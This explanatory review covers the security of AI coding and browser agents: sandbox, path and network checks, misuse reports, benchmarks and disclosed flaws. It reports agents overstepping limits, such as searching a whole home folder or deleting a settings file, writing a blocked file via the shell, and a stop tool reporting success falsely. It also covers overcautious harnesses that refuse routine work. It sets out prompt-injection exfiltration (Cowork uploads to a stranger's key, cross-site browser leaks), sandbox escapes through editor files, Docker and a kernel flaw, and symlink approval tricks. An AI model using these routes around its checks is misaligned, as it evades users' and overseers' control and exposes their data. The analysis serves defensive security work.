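Two of the successful attacks came from a task where the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program to carry out whatever the file said, which defeated the separation between the two models. In another case, the user let a document determine a payment. Several information-flow designs fail in cases like these, and *The LLMbda Calculus* treats these failures as a limit of the whole approach. If Ana tells her agent to open whatever link an email recommends, tracking the data won't reveal that the sender is dishonest.

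### Research without following links

Most current products don't work this way, so their designers still have to decide whether an agent may follow links. As dyb notes, an agent that can't follow links can't go through a multi-page listing or look up the references in a manual. Such an agent reading the 2024 Git announcement would have to find the mailing-list debate with a search engine, and if the search missed it, Ana would have to paste in the address.

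This affects a common and growing use of AI. Page fetches prompted by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to figures Chen and colleagues cite from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites.

OpenAI's rule restricts the agent less here, because the agent can follow any link to an indexed page. Anthropic's stricter rule for its chat app limits the agent more but gives a malicious site far fewer ways to extract data. It doesn't eliminate leaks either. If three search results belong to the same owner, the agent's choice to open one of them or none can reveal up to two bits to that owner, and more if the agent searches again.

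dyb suggests a compromise in which the agent follows links only on domains that the user has named in the conversation. Ana could name `docs.example.org`, and the agent could then read the whole manual. A malicious site would get this access only if she sent the agent there herself. This suits long documents on one site better than open-ended research, where she doesn't know the domains in advance. dyb also proposes watching for patterns like the one in Paul's attack, with about 30 quick fetches from one site, each address one character longer than the last, but admits that ordinary multi-page documents can look similar.

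It may be simpler to keep private data away from the agent that browses. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. An agent with no memories, files or logged-in accounts can follow links freely, and its choices reveal little beyond the question it is researching. That would work well for the Git release, but not if Ana wanted to compare her insurance policy with offers on the web, because the agent would need the policy to judge which offers to open.

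## How often work needs to leave the project, and what refusing costs

An agent that refuses every outside target loses nothing on a task that never needs one. If most tasks are like this, or if agents can easily find another way to do the work, refusing is the obvious choice over following links or asking about them. Users of Cursor and Antigravity have complained about blocked work, but their complaints don't show how much work a boundary blocks.

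### What 290 reports of misuse can show

Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software flaws. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. To label causes and effects, they worked through 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

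In 42% of harmful cases, the agent reached beyond the project into system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) or secrets such as login keys (13%). Agents often had good reason to go there, such as reading settings or installing packages. In one case, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, losing all the user's server settings and access tokens. A ban on outside writes would have saved the file but also stopped the installation.

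At other times, leaving the project served no purpose. In 50 reports, the model did more than the user had asked. For example, an agent told to find a file in the project searched the whole home folder. The user would lose nothing if a search like that were refused.

The table shows how many reports involved each kind of cause. A report can appear in more than one row, and causes within a row can overlap.

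| Source of the problem | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed safeguards (147), rigid policies (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

The failed safeguards include 41 reports of badly fitting sandboxes, which are the most directly relevant to the downsides of refusing. Some of those sandboxes were too loose, so fewer than 14% of the reports describe a sandbox that blocked work.

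None of these percentages measures how often agents leave a project, because Zhong and colleagues did not count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. People post when an agent wipes a drive, but rarely when it reads a settings file outside the project without trouble, so the sample leaves out nearly all successful crossings. It probably misses many refusals too, because a user whose build fails in a sandbox can turn the sandbox off without reporting it. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Copilot for 28, but the difference may only mean that more people use Claude Code or report its problems in public.

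### How often agents leave a sandbox in daily use

In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 Codex actions, about one in 14 needed something outside the sandbox. At that rate, a task of 100 actions would cross the boundary about seven times, although crossings probably cluster in certain jobs, such as installing packages. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratio depends on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

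The count also leaves out most reads outside the project, because Codex's default mode lets the agent read files without approval and restricts where it can write and whether it can use the network. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the actions that needed approval were often ordinary network calls or simple Python scripts. The reviewing model approved nearly all of them, so refusing them all would have blocked about 100 actions that it approved for every one that it rejected as too risky.

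Codex might have found another way to do some of that work, as it did after more than half of the reviewer's denials. But the reviewer denies only unusually risky actions, and it explains why. A safer way to delete files may be easier to find than a substitute for a package that Codex can't download.

Permission prompts also indicate how much work stays inside the project. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had cut prompts by 84% in internal use. Before that, Claude Code prompted users about most commands and edits, wherever they took effect. With sandboxing, it prompts them only when a command tries to go beyond the sandbox's limits. If people's work stayed roughly the same, at most about 16% of the earlier prompts were for actions that needed to cross those limits.

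The 84% estimate applies only to the limits Anthropic chose. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox allowed reads, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of Claude Code also refusing to read outside the project.

Cursor reports a smaller reduction, with sandboxed agents stopping 40% less often than unsandboxed ones (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*). The two companies count different things and start from different defaults, so the gap between 84% and 40% doesn't show that one sandbox fits the work better. Internet access is the most common reason Cursor's agents ask to leave the sandbox. Betts and colleagues add that many commands need unexpected permissions even for basic test or build steps.

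A stricter boundary causes other problems. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs commands in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen. Anthropic made this boundary fixed because it did not expect office workers to judge shell commands. At first, local MCP servers also ran inside the virtual machine, but some needed programs on the user's computer, such as databases, and updates to the virtual machine broke others. Anthropic moved the servers outside, so the virtual machine no longer confines them. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

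### A test of 112 routine tasks

Zhong and colleagues also tested tasks that require a path outside the project. Each of their 112 tasks asked for a single operation, such as reading, overwriting, copying, moving or deleting a file, or searching a folder. They combined 18 operations with paths inside the project, paths outside it, and symbolic links that led outside. Because the products have different built-in tools, the researchers told every agent to use shell commands.

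A test driver ran each agent in a simulated terminal, with fresh files for each task and a three-minute limit. It approved every permission request and chose "don't ask again" where the product offered it. A checker then compared the files with the expected result. The table gives the success rates and the average number of user responses each agent needed per task. The first row is Claude Code running on YoloFS, the file system that prompts the user about each outside path.

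| Tool | Success inside | Success outside | Success through links | Answers inside | Answers outside | Answers through links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Claude Code | 100% | 97% | 95% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Copilot CLI | 100% | 97% | 86% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemini CLI | 92% | 55% | 63% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

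The percentages fit a split of 54 tasks inside the project, 36 outside it and 22 through links. Claude Code's 97% on outside paths would then be a single failure, so the small differences between the top tools mean little. Gemini CLI did clearly worse, and in most of its failures its built-in policy blocked access to a path outside the project.

Gemini CLI's 55% understates how much complete refusal would hurt performance on these tasks. Every outside task named a target outside the project, so a harness that refused all such targets would have scored zero. Gemini CLI denied outside paths only in its built-in tools, and its successes presumably came from shell commands that the policy didn't cover. But it also failed 8% of the tasks inside the project, where the boundary wasn't the problem, so its model or other tools may account for some of the gap.

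Refusing didn't spare the user any interruptions either. Gemini CLI needed more answers from the user than any other tool, because it kept trying after the policy had blocked it. On tasks with links it made 5.7 tool calls on average, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code. Betts and colleagues saw the same behavior at Cursor, where agents repeated blocked commands unchanged. They changed the harness to tell the agent which limit had stopped the command and sometimes suggest asking for more access. The agents then recovered much better, and their scores on Cursor's internal tests rose significantly. A harness can therefore prevent some of the problems refusal causes by explaining the refusal to the agent.

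Codex succeeded on every task, but on outside paths it needed about twice as many tool calls as Claude Code (2.1 against 1.1). It tried each command in its sandbox first, and when the sandbox blocked the command, Codex asked for approval and ran it again outside. The extra call hardly matters for a single file operation, but running everything twice could be a nuisance when a long build fails near the end.

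These conditions favoured tools that request approval. The driver approved every request immediately, whereas a real user might be away or might refuse. No task included an attacker, so every refusal counted as a failure and no approval did harm. A harness that followed every path without requesting approval would have done very well. The tests used models from early 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Newer models may waste fewer calls after a refusal, but they can't read a file that the harness reliably blocks.

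The test doesn't measure how often work needs to leave the project, because Zhong and colleagues chose how many tasks would. It does show that when a user wants something done to an outside file, an agent that asks first needs about one answer from the user, while an agent that refuses usually leaves the task undone.

### Tasks that span several websites

For an agent in a browser, the closest equivalent of a project folder is the site where the task begins. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment of 28 linked websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. Of its 56 ordinary tasks, 22 (39%) require moving information from one site to another. A person might, for example, want the specifications of several laptops copied from shops into a note-taking site. If a harness blocked all such transfers, the agent could complete at most 34 tasks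 (61%).

Many tasks in other web collections also involve more than one site. *WebAnything* (2026) describes 6,172 tasks for training agents, and automatic labelling marked 37.7% of them as involving more than one site. *Odysseys* (2026) contains 200 long tasks, each involving at most three categories of website, with an average of 1.9. That average is possible only if at least two in five tasks involve more than one category, and therefore more than one site.

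These figures are better evidence that crossing sites is a normal part of web tasks than of how often it happens. Researchers or their models wrote the tasks, often to be difficult, so the figures don't measure what people do online. The close match between 39% and 37.7% is probably a coincidence.

The choice of tasks also affects how much a defence appears to interfere with ordinary work. Zverev and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark, WASP, limits ordinary tasks to one website. A rule that blocked every transfer between sites would not prevent an agent from completing any of those tasks.

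Results varied widely for a related defence, which hides untrusted content, such as user reviews, from the agent and lets a separate model read it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that agents completed about as many tasks with this defence as without it, at up to 1.84 times the cost. When Zverev and colleagues tried it on their own tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, completion fell from 88% to 57% on the 41 tasks whose steps don't depend on private or untrusted data. The separate model can pass back only restricted values such as numbers, and allowing it to return hidden text recovered part of the loss.

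Asking the user before an agent moves data between sites appears to have little effect on task scores or speed. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a check called SOPGuard to an open-source browser agent. SOPGuard records which origin each piece of data came from and asks the user before the agent writes it into a page from a different origin. On four sets of tasks, scores with and without the check differed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and tasks took 2% to 6% longer with it.

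These results show the drawbacks of checking and asking, not of refusing. Wang and colleagues chose not to block all transfers because people often want them. They give the example of a user asking the agent to send a shipping address from a shop to a trusted contact on Discord.

On the 28-site test, SOPGuard asked for 0.22 approvals per completed task, so at most about 22% of those tasks needed approval and would have been blocked if it had refused instead of asking. This is less than the share of tasks that cross sites (39%), presumably because SOPGuard checks only what the agent writes into a page, not which pages it visits.

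SOPGuard interferes less with the work, but it also gives less protection. In a test that let the attacker dictate a model's output once the model had read the attacker's text, 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues designed on the same principles as CaMeL, stopped all of them. It needed 1.84 approvals per completed task, because it also checks whether untrusted text could have influenced an action on a site where the user may have an account. When every request was approved, SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this was about 5 percentage points less than with no defence. SPIDES would complete far fewer tasks if it refused every action for which it now asks approval.

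The way a harness tracks data also affects how often it flags harmless actions. A cautious harness might treat anything the agent writes as if it could contain data from every page the agent has read. If Ana checked her email and then posted a comment about a film, the harness would treat the comment as a transfer from her email. Wang and colleagues found that such a rule would cause many false alarms. SOPGuard instead has the model identify which earlier data it used. The stronger models they tested did this accurately, but the check then depends partly on the model it is meant to restrain.

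### Crossings that users can approve in advance

Refusing to leave the project causes fewer problems if the user can list the necessary sites or folders before the agent starts. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that this kind of planning is possible for many web tasks. It found that for every benchmark task it examined, a program could fix the sequence of steps before the agent read any page. In 81% of the tasks, the program would need no language model while it ran, and in the other 19% it would need one only to process data.

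One of its example tasks is to create a code repository from a list of films on Wikipedia. The task involves two sites, but the request makes clear which kind of source and destination the agent needs. Because the films would affect only what the agent writes and not where it goes, a harness could allow that transfer in advance and refuse any other.

This wouldn't work on most of the web today. The analysis covered only whether the steps could be fixed in advance, and it identifies missing website interfaces as the main obstacle. The 28-site test is also less encouraging, because in seven of its 22 cross-site tasks the agent had to read private or untrusted data before it could choose its actions. Open-ended research is harder still because nobody can list the sites beforehand.

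### Reads, writes and fetches

The evidence best supports refusing writes outside the project. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex confine writes to chosen folders, and Anthropic and OpenAI report that most work continues without interruption. Writes and deletions made up 83% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues recorded, though many of those took place inside the project, where a boundary wouldn't prevent them. The usual exceptions, such as a neighbouring project or a package manager's shared folder, are easy to approve in advance.

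Refusing fetches disrupts more work. Cursor's agents leave their sandbox most often to access the internet, and ordinary network calls often need approval in Codex. A coding agent may still manage with a short list of allowed hosts for packages and documentation. That is harder for a research or shopping agent, since about two in five tasks in the web collections involve several sites.

There is hardly any evidence from daily use about reads outside the project. Anthropic's 84% and OpenAI's sample come from set-ups that let the agent read outside the project. The 112 tasks did include outside reads, but Zhong and colleagues grouped the results by path location, so the results don't separate reading a file from changing it. The reports of builds failing in Cursor and Antigravity suggest that a general ban on outside reads would disrupt a good deal of ordinary coding. A ban limited to folders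 that hold login keys and other secrets should disrupt far less, although a build that uses one of those keys to download private code would still fail.

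## Whether a boundary check can cover every route

Refusing an outside target protects it only if the agent can't reach the same target another way. If Ana's harness blocks its file tool from opening her diary but a shell command can still open it, the refusal gives the diary very little protection. The case for refusal therefore depends on how many routes current products leave open, and on whether a better-placed check would close them.

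In 1972, James Anderson set a standard for such checks with three criteria for a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to a resource. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering by the programs it governs, and simple enough to verify. Li and colleagues apply these criteria to coding agents. A rule in the prompt fails all three. A check in the harness can do better, but it prevents bypass only on the route it covers.

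### One outside file and several ways to write it

Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI with the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in fresh containers with no internet connection. The tools ran without their interactive interfaces, so nobody could answer a prompt. Each ran in three permission modes: the default, a mode for edits, and a bypass mode.

The researchers used two main kinds of run. In a scripted run, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows whether the harness blocks an action regardless of how a model behaves. In a real-model run, the model chose its own actions, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times. They judged the results by inspecting the container afterwards, because a tool's output can be wrong. One tool had printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

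In the path test, the agent had to write a harmless marker file outside the workspace. The scripted runs tried the file tool, the shell, a symbolic link and a path containing `..`.

| Tool | Protection in the default and edits modes | File tool in bypass mode | Shell in bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Approval prompt | Writes the file | Writes the file |
| Codex CLI | Kernel sandbox | Writes the file | Writes the file |
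| Gemini CLI | Path check in the file tool | Refuses | Writes the file |

Gemini CLI's file tool did best. It blocked the outside write even in bypass mode, and neither the link nor the dots got past it. But when the real model was given the task, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

This test involved no attacker. The task called for the file, and the model found another way to produce it, which the person who set the task might welcome. But the refusal did not change the outcome, and an agent following an injected instruction could use the same route.

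The two protections that held in the other modes differ in strength. Codex's sandbox blocks the write by itself. Claude Code's prompt stopped the write when nobody was there to approve it, so the test doesn't show whether a tired user would. Li and colleagues state more broadly that none of these checks applies to shell commands. For Codex, that can only be true in bypass mode, because its sandbox covers commands as well as file operations.

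### Fetches, sub-agents and leftover processes

The network test used a web page on an internal host, the kind of machine that request forgery targets. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have built-in fetch tools that check the host before connecting, but a scripted shell command reached the page under all three products.

When the real model chose the actions, Codex's agent fetched the page in all five runs and Gemini CLI's fetched it in one. Claude Code's agent never tried, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's choice of action, since the harness would not have stopped a shell command. All three products used the same model, so the difference probably comes from their standing instructions and tools. Codex, for instance, has no fetch tool, so the shell is the obvious choice. Its default sandbox restricts network access, so the Codex result presumably applies only where the user has lifted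 that restriction.

Many harnesses let an agent start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. This gives the parent no extra access, but it misses a chance to reduce the risk. If Ana's agent starts a sub-agent just to summarise a stranger's web page, the sub-agent gets whatever access its parent has to her disk, even though it needs none.

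Programs often get access keys from environment variables (settings passed to a process when it starts) rather than from files. Under every harness, one process could read the variables of another process belonging to the same user, so a rule that blocks the folder of login keys would not protect a key stored this way. When the researchers asked for such a secret, Codex's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four. Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time, but no check in the harness made it do so.

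A process can also keep running after the user tries to stop it. Claude Code's stop tool reported success while the process kept running. Codex stopped its task properly, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool. If Ana tries to stop a background script because she no longer trusts it, the script may keep its access without her knowing.

### What five runs can establish

Five successes in five runs are consistent with a wide range of true rates. Li and colleagues estimate that range with the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples. When all *n* runs succeed, the lower end of the 95% interval is *n* / (*n* + 3.84), which for five runs is 5 / 8.84, or about 0.57. Gemini CLI's model might therefore turn to the shell every time, or only a little more than half the time.

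The same method gives a range of 4% to 62% for Gemini CLI, which made one fetch in five runs, and 0% to 43% for Claude Code, which made none. The ranges for Codex and Claude Code don't overlap, but Gemini CLI's overlaps with both. The researchers would have needed 73 successes in 73 runs to get a range with a lower end of 95%.

A much smaller sample is enough to show that a route exists, because one successful write proves that the file tool's refusal can be bypassed. The scripted runs are the best evidence for this, since they don't depend on how a model happens to behave. But repeating a scripted run adds little, so the 45 scripted sub-agent runs amount to nine combinations of product and mode, each confirmed five times.

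The results apply only to the product versions tested. A different model might stop and report the refusal instead of looking for another tool. The study didn't measure how often an attack would succeed, so Ana can't use it to judge how much danger she is in.

### Checking a tool and checking a process

A path check inside a file tool runs when the model calls that tool, but not when it calls the shell tool. Copying the check into the shell tool wouldn't help much, because a command's text doesn't reliably show which files the command will open.

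A process sandbox attaches the restriction to the running program instead. If Ana's agent starts a shell, the shell starts Python, and Python opens her diary, the kernel applies the same rule to Python as to the agent. Anthropic says all processes started by Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit the sandbox's limits. For network access, Li and colleagues also call for rules that apply to the process and are checked when it connects. They would add limits on each task's connections and bandwidth.

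This answers their path and network experiments well. In their own audit of defences, a sandbox around the agent meets all three of Anderson's criteria.

But a sandbox restricts only the processes inside it, and Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, the file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the user's machine. The file tools have their own permission checks, but an MCP server is a separate program with whatever access Ana's account gives it. If she installs one that can read any file, the agent can use it to read the diary even if the shell sandbox works perfectly. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine puts these parts under the same restriction, but a local service outside the container then needs its own connection.

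Even a complete sandbox must let the agent write somewhere. Li and colleagues found that all three agents could change their own settings files in bypass mode, and that Gemini CLI could also do so in edits mode. They did not show that the products adopted the changes. But other programs do act on files that an agent has written, and no boundary around the agent's process covers what those programs do.

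### Files that other programs act on

Suppose a sandbox confines the agent's writes to `/home/ana/shop`. Ana's code editor runs outside the sandbox and uses instructions in the same folder to build, test and start the project. If the agent changes one of those instructions, the editor may later run a command with Ana's full permissions. A boundary check that works correctly would not prevent this, because the agent wrote only where it was allowed to.

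Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reported seven flaws of this general kind in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They work for Pillar Security. The company sells software that monitors these handovers, so it benefits if the problem looks widespread. The fixes that followed are better evidence than the company's general claims.

| Product | Missing check | Response |
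|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension ran the project's Python interpreter without checking whether the agent had changed it | Fixed |
| Cursor | Path rules recognised Git's private folder by its usual name and missed one with another name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a project settings file without separate approval | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Severity lowered |
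| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed every operation that its rules did not forbid | Severity lowered |
| Codex | A list of safe commands went by the command's name and ignored its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Sandboxed commands could contact Docker, which has wider access | Responses differed |

The first four fit Ana's case exactly, because in each a program outside the sandbox acted on a file in the workspace. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), the US government's public record of the third flaw, confirms that Cursor could run the commands when an agent finished its turn. It lists GitHub's severity score of 8.5 out of 10.

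Docker poses a slightly different problem because it runs in the background with its own access to the machine, so a confined command that can connect to it can use it to get around the confinement. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* lists this flaw as fixed, but Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, describes three different responses. Cursor fixed it. OpenAI paid for the report but classed it as informational, because its current permissions block the connection unless the user allows it. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already covered the risk. Anthropic likewise warns Claude Code users about allowing such connections.

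Google judged the two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit because a user would first have to trust a malicious repository or be deceived. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch them. Its reasoning resembles Anthropic's defence of its link prompt and has the same weakness, because programmers routinely open other people's repositories.

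A harness can ask before the agent creates or changes a file that makes another program run something. Cohen and colleagues also want products to record whether the user, the repository or the agent made each file. Both measures require the harness to know which files matter, and that depends on what Ana has installed. Their other proposal is to run the helper programs under the agent's restrictions wherever possible. This doesn't require a complete list of those files, but it may remove access that the editor needs for Ana's own work.

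Staging changes, as in YoloFS, would also help, because the editor would keep using the old settings until Ana reviewed them. But she would still have to spot one altered settings file among perhaps dozens of ordinary edits.

The harness is itself a program that acts on workspace files. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports that Claude Code read a project's settings before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Three of the reported flaws let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept before reading or running those settings.

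Notes that an agent keeps for later sessions create a slower version of the problem. Li and colleagues found that in all three products, text an agent wrote to a memory file became part of the model's input in the next session. Text in the user's personal memory file was included in every project. A bad instruction saved while the agent works on one repository could therefore affect Ana's other work. Deleting the file still leaves a copy of the text in the session's transcript.

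### Permitted sites that accept data for anyone

A network allowlist checks where data is going. It usually doesn't check whose account will receive it.

Claude Cowork had this gap when it came out in January 2026. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that Cowork limited outgoing requests to a list of domains to stop injected instructions from sending files away. The list included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. That service also stores files for any customer with a valid access key.

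Two days after Cowork's launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that hidden instructions in a document could give Cowork a stranger's key and make it upload the user's files to the stranger's account without asking for approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but PromptArmor also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak data in a different scenario. The allowlist worked as designed, because every request went to a permitted address.

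This is an odd variant of Hardy's story because Cowork combined two people's authority. It read with its user's permission and wrote with the stranger's, and each permission was valid by itself.

Anthropic had already heard of the weakness. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described the same leak in Claude's chat product. Anthropic first closed that report, then confirmed on 30 October that it should have stayed open.

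The fix adds a proxy, a program that intercepts traffic from Cowork's virtual machine to Anthropic's service. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use someone else's key. The proxy sits inside the virtual machine because, according to Anthropic, its servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's software. The proxy also blocks a feature that would let a request make the server fetch something for the sender.

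Anthropic concluded that each entry on an allowlist is better understood as permission for everything the domain can do. Ana may add GitHub so that the agent can download code, but GitHub also accepts uploads to accounts that anyone can create. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to allow leaks.

Repeating the Cowork fix for other sites is harder. Anthropic runs the service, issues the token and knows that only one account is legitimate. For GitHub, a harness would need to decrypt each request and check whether the credentials in it were Ana's. By default, the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox checks only the host name and doesn't decrypt traffic. Anthropic warns that a program can sometimes give the proxy a permitted name and still reach a different host, and it recommends a decrypting proxy to users who need more certainty. That proxy can read all the traffic,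 including Ana's passwords, so she has to trust it too.

Narrower credentials are a simpler partial remedy. If the agent's own GitHub key is read-only, the agent can't use it to upload anything. This doesn't prevent uploads with a key that an attacker supplies, which was the problem in Cowork.

### Browsers that carry one site's data to another

Browsers keep origins apart, but an agent that puts text from several of them into one conversation undoes much of that separation.

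In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* described four areas that should be kept separate: the agent's conversation, the model provider's servers, each site the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Almost every tool moves data between them. One brings a stranger's text into the conversation, another brings in private data from a site, and a third sends data out. Each tool may look harmless on its own, but an attacker can combine them.

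The agents that Trail of Bits examined automatically reused the user's cookies, which sites use to recognise someone who has logged in. A malicious page could therefore make the agent collect private information from another site and send it elsewhere. This attack closely resembles cross-site request forgery, in which one site makes the browser send a request to another under the user's login. In a different test, the agent silently logged the user in to the attacker's account. The session would have looked normal, but anything the user typed there would have gone to the attacker.

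Lists of permitted sites didn't stop every leak. In one test, data leaked through the name lookup that comes before a web request, even though the address belonged to a permitted domain.

The security company doesn't name the browsers, whose makers declined a coordinated disclosure, or give success rates. Its tests show that several products had the flaws, but not how many browsers have them or how reliably they can be exploited.

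Its simplest remedy is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser with no cookies, history or stored data. This keeps private pages out of the conversation and prevents the agent from acting under the user's name. But the agent would be much less useful to Ana, since it couldn't fill her basket at the grocer until she logged in again in that browser.

Trail of Bits also proposes a stricter form of the same-origin policy for agents. The harness keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. Once the list has one origin, the agent may contact only that origin. Once it has two or more, the agent may contact none, because nobody can tell which page influenced the model.

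Under this rule, an agent that has read Ana's recipe can't contact the grocer. It would also stop 22 of the 56 tasks in the SPIDES test environment, because they move information between sites. Web search counts as several origins at once, so the agent could search at the start of a conversation but, on a literal reading, couldn't open any of the results. Chrome's design is more permissive. It lets one task use several origins that a separate model has judged relevant, so safety depends partly on that model's judgement.

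Even the strict rule leaves a gap, because one site can hold text from many people. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a message containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages. If it had a tool for using the page, it could send them back through Instagram's own chat. The message, the private data and the reply all belong to one origin, so an origin check wouldn't block any of these steps. Slack, GitHub and any other site that displays other users' text have the same problem. A defence would have to separate authors within a site, which a list of addresses can't do. Information-flow designs attempt this.

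### How far overlapping layers help

The usual reply to these examples is that no single check has to cover every route. Anthropic recommends first limiting the agent's environment, then adding defences in the model and restricting outside content, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

In a February 2026 exercise inside the company, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. The prompt also included instructions to read cloud login details and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox that hid the login folder or blocked the outside address would have prevented the leak whatever the model decided.

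The layers need to be independent for this to work, but they often share exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether the sandbox applies to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a careless approval can get a command past it. Cowork's first design had no such process, because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no agent, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside.

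Another exception in Cowork is that its web search and fetch tools don't pass through its network controls, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*. An administrator who limits the virtual machine to three domains therefore hasn't limited what the agent can look up. Li and colleagues found the same split between tools, except that in Cowork the shell is confined and the fetch tool isn't.

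The enforcement code can also have bugs. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a flaw in which Claude Code's network sandbox treated a setting meant to block all traffic as permission to allow everything. Anthropic fixed it in November 2025. In its review, Anthropic says the widely used components, such as the virtual machine software, had been dependable, and that the proxy it wrote itself failed. That is a good reason to prefer mature tools, though they also have flaws.

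TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that the company Accomplish AI got an agent out of Cowork's virtual machine through a flaw in the Linux kernel. The agent then read and changed files across the host Mac without a permission prompt. Anthropic had written in May 2026 that two of Cowork's isolation mechanisms would still work if an agent took full control inside the virtual machine. Accomplish AI says they didn't keep the agent from reaching the host's files.

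Linux developers fixed the kernel flaw in June. According to TechRadar, Anthropic acknowledged the report without issuing a direct fix, and the next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default. An agent that escapes there doesn't end up on Ana's computer, so it can't read her diary unless she has supplied it for the task. An agent can still send the files she does supply to any permitted site that accepts them.

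## Whether reviewers notice a dangerous target

Suppose a path leads from Ana's workspace to her login key. If the harness follows it without asking, only the model that chose the path can notice the danger. If the harness asks first, the user or a reviewing model can also notice it. Researchers tested users and both kinds of model in 2026, and all three regularly let dangerous actions through, sometimes because they lacked a fact that the harness could have supplied and sometimes despite having the fact.

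### What six coding tools showed their users

The link disguised as a settings file, which Wiz reported to Anthropic, was part of a wider test called GhostApproval, published in July 2026. Wiz gave six coding tools a project containing such a link, and all six followed the link and wrote to its target.

| Tool | What the user saw | When the tool wrote | Response by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A request to edit the file, under the link's name | After approval | Report closed; later versions warn about links |
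| Cursor | The proposed changes, under the link's name | After approval | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A permission request with the link's path | After approval | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button | Before the user could object | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before the user chose | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Augment | No request at all | Without asking | Acknowledged, no fix |

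In Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, the user could refuse the change beforehand but couldn't see where the link led, which a better prompt would show. In Amazon Q and Windsurf, even an accurate prompt would have come too late, because the buttons could only undo a change already on the disk. Undoing a change to a login file doesn't help if someone has already used it. Augment had no prompt and needed one. It also followed links to read files without asking, and in one test it repeated the contents of a fake credentials file in the chat.

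Google, Amazon and Cursor each took about three months to release a fix. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took nearly four months to acknowledge the report. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* noted that Windsurf and Augment users might still be exposed when Wiz published its findings.

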